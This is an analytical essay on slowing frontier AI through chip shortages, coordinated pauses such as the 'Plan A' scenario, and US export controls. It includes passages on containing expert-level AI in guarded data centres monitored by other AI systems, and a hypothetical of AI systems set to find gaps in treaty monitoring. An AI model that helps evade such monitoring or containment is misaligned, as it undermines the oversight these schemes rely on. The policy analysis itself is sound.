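| Compute | Probably a decrease, because safety teams compete with products, training and other research for the same chips |
| Model access | Longer with each model, because its successor arrives later, although outsiders may face higher prices and tighter limits |
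| AI labour | More expensive, because every AI researcher a safety team runs uses chips that could serve customers |
| Elapsed time | Three to six more months in the worked case |

Gan's assumed learning curve gives a rough idea of how much competition for chips could slow safety research. If the shortage halved safety's share of the chips for twelve months, safety learning would run at about 85 percent of its normal rate. A capability due at the end of the year would arrive three months late if algorithms kept their pace, but by then safety researchers would have made only about 1.2 months more progress than they would have made by the original date without the shortage. If safety's share fell to a quarter of its usual size, they would have gained nothing.

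Governments that negotiate a pause have already decided that the risk deserves attention, and may also fund safety work. A shortage creates no such commitment, and its timing depends on factory schedules and financial markets. In Bostrom's model, a month of delay just after AGI arrives is worth many times more than a month of delay before it, but no one can time a memory shortage to start then.

### When the shortage ends

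A shortage can end abruptly, because high prices prompt many companies to build at once and their factories may open around the same time. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes a risk of future overcapacity in memory chips. Demand could also fall before the new factories open. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chip makers may be counting on the same few buyers, though he thought supply still trailed demand for now (Fakti.bg, *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията на производителите на чипове*). By December, brokers were describing start-ups that had rented more servers than they needed (The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). If demand falls, a developer that still has money could expand quickly and cheaply.

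The size of the rebound depends on what was scarce. After a legal pause on training, developers can restart with every chip that factories made in the meantime, as Gan's laboratory did. A shortage of memory or factory capacity leaves no such stock, because nobody made the missing chips. In the worked case, B is then close to zero, and the delay of three or six months remains unless chip production later grows faster than its old trend. Researchers may still have a few unused ideas, such as methods that help only in training runs larger than their chips allowed.

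A power shortage can leave a larger overhang. Suppose a lack of electricity causes the whole slowdown in the worked case, all the chips that would have been running are in warehouses, and the power arrives at the end of the year. Compute then returns to its old trend, and the three months lost to slower hardware growth are recovered for any capability that is still far off. If algorithmic progress slowed too, another three months of delay remain at first and shrink as researchers run more experiments.

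Actual stockpiles are probably too small for a full recovery. At the reported rate, a year's chip deliveries to Amazon would cost about $38 billion, roughly a sixth of its planned capital spending for 2026, and Amazon is storing only some of those chips. Morgan Stanley also expects that customers who cannot install their chips may delay deliveries or cancel orders. The longer the power shortage lasts, the larger the share of missing chips that were never made, rather than stored.

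## Delay through a coordinated pause

Unlike a shortage, a coordinated pause lets governments choose what to stop. Larger training runs, better algorithms and newly made chips all advance frontier AI, and an agreement can halt one of them while the others continue. The gains from the others build up during the pause, and developers can use them the day it ends.

| What the pause stops | What continues | What has built up by the end |
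|---|---|---|
| Training runs above today's size | Algorithmic research and chip production | Unused chips and untried methods |
| Algorithmic research | Chip production and larger training runs | More chips, on which research can restart much faster |
| Chip production | Algorithmic research on existing chips | Few or no chips, and some methods that need larger runs |
| All three | Hidden projects | Whatever the hidden projects have found |

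Capping training runs alone is the weakest option. In the worked example, a twelve-month cap leaves the frontier six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the rebound after the cap lifts shrinks that delay towards zero for capabilities still far off. Stopping chip production and research as well would delay the frontier by the full twelve months, but inspectors would have to monitor factories, data centres and researchers at the same time.

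The most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would hold algorithms back and let compute grow. AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a scenario it recommends. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author, as saying the idea is to move quickly to AI as capable as the top human experts and pause there. Semafor's description of the plan as a call for a temporary pause on frontier research is therefore only partly right. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent.

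### Finding and watching the chips

The United States and China don't trust each other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would begin with new chips. The few companies that can design advanced AI chips and the few factories that can make them are all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. Both governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers and put inspectors in the factories.

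Existing chips take more work to find. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Alexander reports an estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent of all AI chips. The owners would then have to move the chips into licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country could enter.

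Equipment inside those data centres would show both governments what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would still regulate its own companies. A critic of the AI Futures Project plan points out that inspectors would tap the optical cables and could read almost everything that people ask AI systems, because the plan sets aside only a small share of chips for fully private use.

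### Why compute grows while algorithms wait

After a short halt, developers in the scenario start training larger models again in January 2030. Both countries set the same limit on how capable the models may be and raise it together. Compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, the same rate as in the worked case, and then 1.3- to 2-fold a year until 2040.

AI Futures Project prefers growth in compute mainly because algorithms leak. Once a method is published, nobody can take it back and a hidden project can use it the same day, but a hidden project can't copy a data centre. Very large models may also be easier to supervise, because a developer can reach a given capability either with a huge model that reasons in readable text or with a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", internal numerical codes that people can't read. Tom Davidson, who criticises the plan in Forethought's *Plan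 A’s problem with dry tinder*, agrees that this is a large advantage.

Companies could still do algorithmic research, but they would have to publish it. The participating countries would then decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Publication would give companies less reason to fund this research, since they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves, and it would let foreign researchers check for dangerous work. Trained models would stay private, partly because anyone who holds a model's parameters can remove its safeguards.

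Publication may slow research less than this suggests. Whoever discovers a method still gets to use it first, and many researchers prefer employers who let them publish. According to a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean accepted a version of this argument on a podcast and said that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mainly on regulators.

In the AI Futures Project scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills after its release. Safety tests would then be out of date as soon as the model started work. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents argue until both countries agree to one. A critic objected that the plan includes no procedure for settling such disputes other than threats. A co-author replied that muddling through with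 full information would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

If regulators can't agree quickly, algorithms will keep improving. One commenter on the scenario imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on training data that hides a real advance. By the time American officials have raised it with their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. In the worked case, halving the rate of algorithmic progress for a year while compute grows fivefold would delay capabilities by only three months, so governments would depend on the capability limit for the rest of the delay.

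### Why the plan has a deadline

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the time a pause gains should be used within a decade or two, because agreements between rivals don't last. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, which then expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden projects would also get closer to dangerous AI with each year of a pause. And the longer the pause, the greater the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented.

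Training also takes less compute over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell only threefold a year, the slowest rate used earlier for the spread of capabilities, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to less than 2 × 10²¹ after ten years. A few chips could do that, and inspectors could not find every such group of chips. Plan A would slow this decline by holding algorithms back, but the agreement would still become harder to enforce each year.

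The plan is to spend the time on alignment research, with AI systems doing most of the work. In the mid-2030s, governments stop raising the capability limit once it reaches about the level of top human experts. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. People give the systems more authority once they trust them, perhaps around 2040.

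Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, thinks people and AI systems working together on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about errors that reviewers and AI systems share. Soares would prefer a full shutdown, and hopes Plan A would produce evidence to persuade governments to support one. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A.

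### The chips that escape

Alexander's estimate of 98.5 percent leaves 1.5 percent of chips outside the inspected data centres. A comment under *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's post about open research questions, quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort started a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear proof. Alexander's 1.5 percent is slightly above that range.

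In the group's model, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, and we can use this to estimate how long a hidden project would need. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, which is 200 times as much research compute as the project has. If each tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, a 200-fold cut slows it about 60-fold, so the project would take about 60 years to make the progress everyone else makes in one.

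This applies that rule far beyond the change it describes. The hidden project could also be bigger, as the group's median estimate, before allowing for detection, is about 1.5 million chips. If a tenfold cut slows progress only 3.5-fold, the low end of the group's range, a project of that size would need ten years. Alexander's estimate of more than a decade is near this lower figure. The hidden project can also use methods that legal companies publish, so it should progress faster than its chip count alone implies.

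The hidden project becomes harder to sustain and conceal over time. One commenter believes that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and a hidden project would struggle to replace them. AI Futures Project also expects detection to improve by 2040, through reliable lie detectors and monitoring that reveals a violation without exposing private data.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson objects that an agreement that lets compute grow makes its own collapse more dangerous. His argument has five steps:

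1. The deal stops algorithmic progress in about 2030, just before AI systems can run AI research by themselves, but factories keep making chips.
2. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, from three years at roughly fivefold a year. One more year at that rate and six slower years add another 100-fold by 2040.
3. According to the AI Futures Project, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
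4. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. By 2040 compute has grown 10,000-fold, which is four steps and makes it 625 times as fast, or roughly 600.
5. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The public list of banned algorithms adds to the danger, because a country that breaks the deal could use them all at once. More companies and countries than in 2030 would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival could do so in secret within a week, so each would be tempted to go first.

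Davidson thinks how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, speeding it up would hardly matter. If the risk were 10 percent because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one.

The speeds are less certain than the argument. The fivefold rule is an estimate of the effect of a single tenfold step, but Davidson applies it four times in a row. The rule also leaves out research that takes time no matter how much compute is available, such as a week-long experiment whose result determines the next one.

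Even a small amount of work that can't be sped up changes the result. If such work takes up 1 percent of the year, a 625-fold speed-up of the rest reduces the year to about 4.2 days, so the real speed-up is 87-fold. If it takes up 5 percent, the year takes 19 days. AI researchers might find ways around some of these waits. The fivefold rule may also already allow for part of them, since research limited only by compute would run ten times as fast on ten times the chips, rather than five. Nineteen days is still much too short for safety research, but it might give another government time to notice.

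### The threat to destroy data centres

Plan A relies on a threat to keep the United States and China in the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other. AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

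Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a violation quickly enough. A country that cheated could copy its models and research out of its data centres before they were bombed, giving it a head start on rebuilding. It could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for gaps in the monitoring. He proposes that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work. Inspectors can take a few days to confirm their suspicions if an explosion takes 19 days, but not if it takes one.

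The other side might also fail to destroy the data centres in time. The cheating country could have secretly disabled the shutdown messages and prepared troops to defend the site, so Davidson proposes keeping its armed forces away from the area. The arrangement gets harder with more countries. If Europe caught up, it would have to put some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then have to trust China to act in order to stop Europe.

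Davidson worries most that a government able to carry out the threat would decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects retaliation if it attacks. Under Plan A, the expectation of retaliation discourages the country that is supposed to enforce the deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own data centres and end up relatively weaker. In 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, but the stored chips that neither could destroy would follow the old shares of 80 and 8 percent. After these attacks, America's advantage would grow from about two to one to ten to one.

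The enforcer would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could rebuild. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to relax its export controls, and he expects far stronger lobbying against an order to bomb factories. He suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would strike without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but an error in the system could destroy much of the world economy.

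The critic of the AI Futures Project plan adds that a government might not know whether a violation had happened. Radar shows a missile launch, and each side knows that the other's radar works, but the evidence for a dangerous advance in AI could be a disagreement among experts. A government that depended less on AI than its rival might also destroy the rival's data centres for an unrelated reason, such as economic advantage.

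### Freezing compute instead

Davidson suggests the opposite design, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better algorithms. This avoids a build-up of compute that would make a later explosion faster. His design is also easier to reverse, because governments could allow more chips if they found that they couldn't trust models with unreadable reasoning, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy valuable data centres to change course. He isn't sure which design is safer, but he would begin by freezing compute.

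Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone helped to produce the scenario, argued for a similar version in the discussion of the AI Futures Project plan. He expects heavy restrictions on the supply of compute to also slow algorithmic progress, and thinks they could by themselves cause a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases. In the AI Futures Project's list of open questions, Larsen accepts that a limit on compute might be easier to enforce than a limit on algorithms.

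Whether 15 to 30 years is plausible depends on how strongly algorithmic progress relies on compute. The table shows when a capability would arrive if compute permanently stopped growing, using the growth rates from the worked case and the research law from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

| How algorithms respond | A capability normally 1 year away arrives after | A capability normally 2 years away arrives after |
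|---|---|---|
| They improve at the old rate | 2 years | 4 years |
| Research law, β = 0.4 | 4 years | 19 years |
| Research law, β = 1 | 15 years | About 390 years |

Habryka's estimate is possible if algorithmic progress depends on compute, but otherwise it is much too high. The longest figures are not reliable forecasts, because the law leaves out human and AI researchers, who could find better methods even with a fixed stock of chips. Gaining decades would also require a freeze of decades, so Alexander's worry about how long agreements last applies here too.

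Kokotajlo's team rejected this design because of its main weakness, which is that legal developers keep finding better algorithms that hidden projects can use. A hidden project also keeps its share of the world's compute. If it starts with 1.5 percent, it still has 1.5 percent after three years. Under Plan A, the legal total grows 100-fold in that time, so the hidden project's share falls to 0.015 percent.

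Forethought lists some ways to reduce the leak. Companies could protect their research better, design software that runs badly on other companies' chips, and favour methods that help only in very large training runs. There is some hope for the last of these, since 86 to 89 percent of the measured gains in the past came from methods that depend on scale. But the hidden project's 500,000 H100s equal about 30 percent of all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A method would be safe from the project only if it were useless at that scale, and the Transformer is certainly useful there.

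One commenter on AI Futures Project's scenario goes further and proposes destroying many existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and the lithography machines they depend on. The commenter guesses that rebuilding and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. In the formula for net delay, this would make B negative, because the delay would keep growing after the agreement ended.

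The time to rebuild could be shorter for a country that had already started. According to a Reuters report quoted in the same discussion, Chinese engineers completed a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine in 2025, and the government wants working chips from it by 2028. Kokotajlo thinks the proposal might be as good as Plan A, though he notes that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world that had given up the rest of its chips.

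### Restricting the research itself

A stricter proposal is to limit what researchers may tell each other. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario thinks that researchers who can talk freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. In that case, neither capping data centres nor making companies publish would help. The commenter wants to restrict advanced work to people with a security clearance, severely punish anyone who passes it on, and keep Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times. American law has long restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons.

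Google published the Transformer, and the companies that now lead the frontier built on it. The commenter reasons that if laboratories had kept their discoveries secret, every rival would have had to repeat the work. The commenter would ideally close the laboratories and ban paid AI research.

Kokotajlo objects that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech has the usual costs, but he is open to them if governments become willing. Another reader objected that if officials of both countries sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn of any efficient algorithm discovered there, and each could run it in secret. The deal would then depend on both being too frightened to use it. The commenter replied that any delay would still be worth having, even though extinction would probably follow within a few years of such a discovery.

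The proposal would act on the largest unknown in both designs, the share of algorithmic progress that continues. It is also the hardest to verify, because inspectors can count chips but cannot monitor researchers' conversations.

### The worked case under each design

A twelve-month freeze on hardware alone delays AI by six months, or by seven to eight under the research law, provided that chip factories also stop and there is no stockpile of chips to release. Progress then resumes at its normal speed.

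The opposite freeze stops algorithmic research for twelve months while compute grows fivefold. Take as the target an advance in methods that would normally arrive after one year, and that a larger training run can't replace. By the AI Futures Project's rule, research speed rises fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute, so it rises with compute to the power 0.7. Fivefold more compute therefore makes research 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times as fast. With time t in years:

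research speed = 5^(0.7t) = e^(1.125t)

Without a freeze, the amount of research that the target needs is the speed added up over the first year:

∫ from 0 to 1 of e^(1.125t) dt = (3.08 − 1) / 1.125 = 1.85

The unit is a year's research at the speed on the day the freeze starts. With a freeze, nothing happens until t = 1, and the same work then takes x years:

∫ from 1 to 1 + x of e^(1.125t) dt = 3.08 × (e^(1.125x) − 1) / 1.125 = 1.85

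Solving this gives x = 0.46 years, or 5.5 months. The target is therefore reached 17.5 months after the freeze started instead of 12, a delay of 5.5 months. If research had resumed along its old path, the delay would have been 12 months. The rebound, B, is the difference, 6.5 months.

The exponent of 0.7 is uncertain. If it were 0.4 or 1, the two values of β from the research law, the target would be 7.2 or 4.4 months late, respectively. The delay also depends on how far away the target is, as it did for Gan's laboratory. An advance that was three months away arrives about ten months late, and one that was two years away arrives about two months late.

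A one-year freeze of either kind therefore delays the same target by about half a year. The two kinds of freeze differ in how fast progress is afterwards, and the difference grows the longer algorithms are frozen.

| Length of the freeze on algorithms | Research speed when it ends | Time then needed for a year's advance | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 times | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
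| 2 years | 9.5 times | 2.1 months | 14 months |
| 3 years | 29 times | 3 weeks | 25 months |

A longer freeze gains more time, but the advance that follows happens faster. After a three-year freeze, researchers would make progress in three weeks that would once have taken a year. If that advance produced AGI, the months just after its arrival, which are the most valuable in Bostrom's model, could pass before anyone had studied the new system properly.

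These figures assume that developers resume when the agreement expires and use the chips they have. The rebound could be larger because developers who know the date will prepare for it by improving the software around their models and saving research to publish or use later. It could also be larger if the agreement collapses without warning, because developers would race without knowing how far the others have got. If governments instead raised a capability limit step by step, developers would use some of the stored compute before the agreement ended. Plan A aims to hand control to trustworthy AI systems before the deal can fail.

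### What rivals gain

A pause with a common capability limit lets followers catch up. In the worked case, the rival company needs three months to reach the limit at its normal pace, and the rival country needs six. Published research would shorten both times. When the pause ends, the leader, both rivals and anyone else who had enough chips to follow are level.

Alexander thinks the deal would appeal to Chinese leaders partly because they are losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. A critic of the AI Futures Project plan doubts this, because China leads in batteries, robots and electricity and may expect to close an eight-month gap without help. Davidson worries that China would gain too much. Under the plan, its share of compute would rise from 8 to 20 percent and its algorithms would be as good as America's, so if the deal broke down, it would have a better chance of winning a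 race than it has today.

Freezing compute would keep competitors closer to their current order. Chinese laboratories would still have about a sixteenth of the compute of the leading American ones, and American companies wouldn't have to publish their methods, though they would still lose some of their lead to drafting.

Neither design stops existing capabilities from reaching more people. Plan A would ban the release of more advanced open-weight models, but it would publish new methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario points out that people could apply those methods to open models they have already downloaded. If compute is frozen but algorithms keep improving, the compute needed to match today's capabilities keeps falling at its usual pace.

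### What safety researchers get from each design

| Input | Algorithms frozen, compute growing | Compute frozen, algorithms improving |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Capability researchers lose much of their work and could move to safety | Capability researchers stay busy, so growth depends on new funding |
| Compute | Fivefold more after a year, though customers want it too | No growth, and safety teams must compete for a fixed stock |
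| Model access | Everyone can study models at the limit for as long as it stays in place | Models change about half as fast as before, and new methods may make their reasoning unreadable |
| AI labour | Many more copies of systems that people have had time to study | A fixed stock of chips, on which better algorithms run more and stronger AI researchers |
| Elapsed time | 5.5 months in the worked case, followed by progress about three times as fast | 6 to 8 months in the worked case, followed by progress at the normal pace |

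Plan A gives safety teams more of nearly everything during the pause, but less time afterward if the deal fails. How much they gain depends on who gets the freed chips. In Gan's assumed learning curve, moving all the compute from capability research to safety makes safety learning 2.2 times as fast. If developers did that for the twelve-month freeze on algorithms and then returned to normal, safety researchers would make about 31 months' worth of progress before the target arrived, compared with 12 months' worth without a pause. The curve depends only on safety's share of the chips, so it leaves out the fivefold growth in the total.

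If the freed chips served customers instead, safety learning would run at half speed during the freeze. Safety researchers would then have made 11.5 months' worth of progress by the time the target arrived, slightly less than with no pause. A freeze on compute would give them about 18 months' worth if their share of the chips stayed the same. Governments that choose to freeze algorithms would therefore need to decide in advance how many of the freed chips go to safety.

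## Delay through export controls

Export controls limit only the country they target, unlike a coordinated pause, which limits every participant equally. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which slows Chinese developers but barely changes when the frontier reaches a given capability. The controls lengthen the leader's lead, but this provides extra time only if the leader later slows down.

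### What the controls restrict

The controls cover AI chips, the fast memory those chips need, and chip-making machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. The United States has also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China.

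Washington has been less consistent about finished chips. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped limited sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips. By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no chips had arrived, partly because Beijing had advised the buyers to hold back.

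In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Their combined processing power is about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips there in the previous quarter.

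### How chips reach China anyway

Before the latest rule, 80,000 Hours reported that American chips would supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies had bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, meant for gaming and design, that were just under the export limits. Smugglers had replaced the labels on Nvidia's best chips with labels from a made-up brand. Enforcement had some effect, since Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring export permits.

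The largest channel was renting computing power. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring it home. This was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised that selling access to computing was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

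Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also applies when a data centre trains models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

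A cluster of 750 chips is small beside a frontier laboratory's, but in about five months it could supply all the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit, so a company might stay under it at each of many separate sites. Splitting chips up this way would hamper large training runs but not experiments that need only dozens or hundreds of chips. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than algorithmic research.

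Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one.

### Why the frontier hardly moves

Chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China go to other buyers. Amazon expects to be short of computing power through 2027. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in a year. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports Nvidia's reply that its backlog of orders would make up the loss. Some capacity may still sit idle for a while, because Asian data centres that used to serve Chinese customers have spare chips.

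If American companies received the diverted chips, the frontier would move forward slightly. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute and takes over every American chip that China would have used, and that those chips would have supplied two thirds of China's compute. American compute would rise by about 7 percent. In the worked case, where effective compute grows 25-fold a year, that equals about eight days of growth.

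The effect on the follower is much larger. Suppose controls halve the rival country's hardware growth for twelve months while its algorithms advance as before. By the same arithmetic as in the shortage, the rival makes nine months of progress while the leader makes twelve. The rival's lag grows from six months to nine, with no net delay to the frontier.

### How large the compute gap is

Published estimates of America's compute advantage over China range from 3.5 to 50 times, mainly because they count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an October analysis for Forethought, estimates that the US has about 9 times as much compute as China in total, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. 80,000 Hours gives a national ratio of 16 to 1, but that figure appears to be the Institute for Progress's comparison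 of leading laboratories.

Some of a country's chips are never used to train a frontier model, so the ratio between countries can differ from the ratio between laboratories. The figures of 16 and 3.5 are harder to reconcile, but they are compatible if the first adds several American laboratories together and the second compares two individual laboratories.

The table converts each ratio into months of progress. The third column uses the institute's estimate that a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, and the fourth uses the growth rates in the worked case.

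| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Months, by the institute's conversion | Months, at the worked case's growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading laboratory in each country | 3.5x | 6 | 5 |
| All AI compute in each country | 9x | 10 | 8 |
| Leading laboratories, with rented chips | 16x | 13 | 10 |
| AI compute that each country makes | 50x | 18 | 15 |

The disagreement over whether the advantage is ninefold or sixteenfold amounts to only two or three months. How the advantage is converted into time matters about as much. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, whereas the conversions in the table give nine to 11 months.

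The leaks account for roughly the difference between the 16-fold gap in total compute and the 50-fold gap in production. If China lost the American chips that make up two thirds of its compute, its total would fall to a third and the 16-fold gap would grow to 48-fold, close to the gap in production. That would delay China by four to five months. Export controls could not take away chips that China already owns, so a loss of that size would take years.

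Compute also affects how quickly a country can regain a lead. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square-root rule in Gan's model.

### Whether scarcity produces better algorithms

Some critics argue that export controls could help everyone advance, because Chinese laboratories that lack chips look harder for efficient methods and publish them, and American laboratories then use the same methods on many more chips. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million.

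In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost, at least in some respects, and argued that this made export controls more important. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so his view needs independent support.

In the worked example, the rival loses three months of hardware progress. To make up the loss, its algorithms would have to advance 1.5 times as fast as usual, making nine months of progress in six. If the leader could use every extra method and had found none of them itself, the frontier would arrive up to three months early. Both conditions are hard to meet, because experiments also need chips.

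The evidence since DeepSeek doesn't show a speed-up of that kind. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot's Kimi K2 used compute more efficiently than American models, and adds that each country's advances soon reach the other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* grants that Chinese laboratories have made major efficiency gains but says American innovations far outnumber them. DeepSeek-V3 also looks exceptionally cheap because it is compared with a Meta model that a critic of MIRI's estimates considered inefficient.

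Recent timing also suggests that greater scarcity has not so far helped Chinese laboratories catch up faster. In July 2026, when they could still rent chips abroad and distil American models fairly freely, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap had shrunk to 6 percent, from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By late November, after both had become harder, estimates of the lag were rising. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips. A few months of data, on indexes that change their methods, can't settle the question.

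The chip shortage has had a clearer effect on hardware. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's, and Huawei's chips have become usable for both training and running models. These changes could eventually make the controls ineffective, although Alexander reports that Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to match American chip production.

### What chip controls leave untouched

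A follower needs few chips to collect another model's answers, and none to read a paper. Chip controls therefore don't stop distillation, open-weight releases or published research, although a follower needs compute to use what it learns. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would also have controlled the export of some models' weights, but the US government never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule removed that control.

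Chip controls also have little effect on how widely China uses AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, points out that open models reduce the compute needed to use AI in factories. The factories then produce data that Chinese companies can use to improve their models without the most advanced chips.

Measures against distillation would probably add more to the US lead than closing the remaining chip leaks. 80,000 Hours equates distillation to a fourfold increase in China's chips, whereas losing every American chip would cut China's supply to a third.

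The new defences are promising but incomplete. OpenAI says that testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But much of the copying involves coding, where a model's actions remain visible. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in February, about 13 million came from MiniMax, which focused on coding agents.

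In the worked case, the effect of controls depends on how much the rival gains from drafting. The table uses the earlier assumption that the rival would be twelve months behind if it relied only on its own research.

| What happens during the twelve months of controls | Rival's lag at the end | Delay of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms advance as before and drafting closes half the distance | 7.5 months | 0 |
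| Algorithms advance as before and drafting gives a constant boost | 9 months | 0 |
| Algorithms slow under the research law | 9.7 to 10.4 months | 0 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 12 months | 0 |
| Algorithms advance as before and drafting stops altogether | 15 months | 0 |

In the first row, the rival's own research falls from 12 months behind to 15, but the larger gap gives it more to copy, which makes up half of the loss. The third and fourth rows again assume that drafting gives a constant boost. In the last row, the rival relies only on its own research, which is 15 months behind.

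### Amodei's limit and Qian's reply

A longer lead matters to people who want to slow AI because it lets one side slow down further on its own. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls on companies to slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He believes an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

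Amodei argues that the second step should slow democracies by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead as large as possible, and supports tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, along with measures against model theft and distillation.
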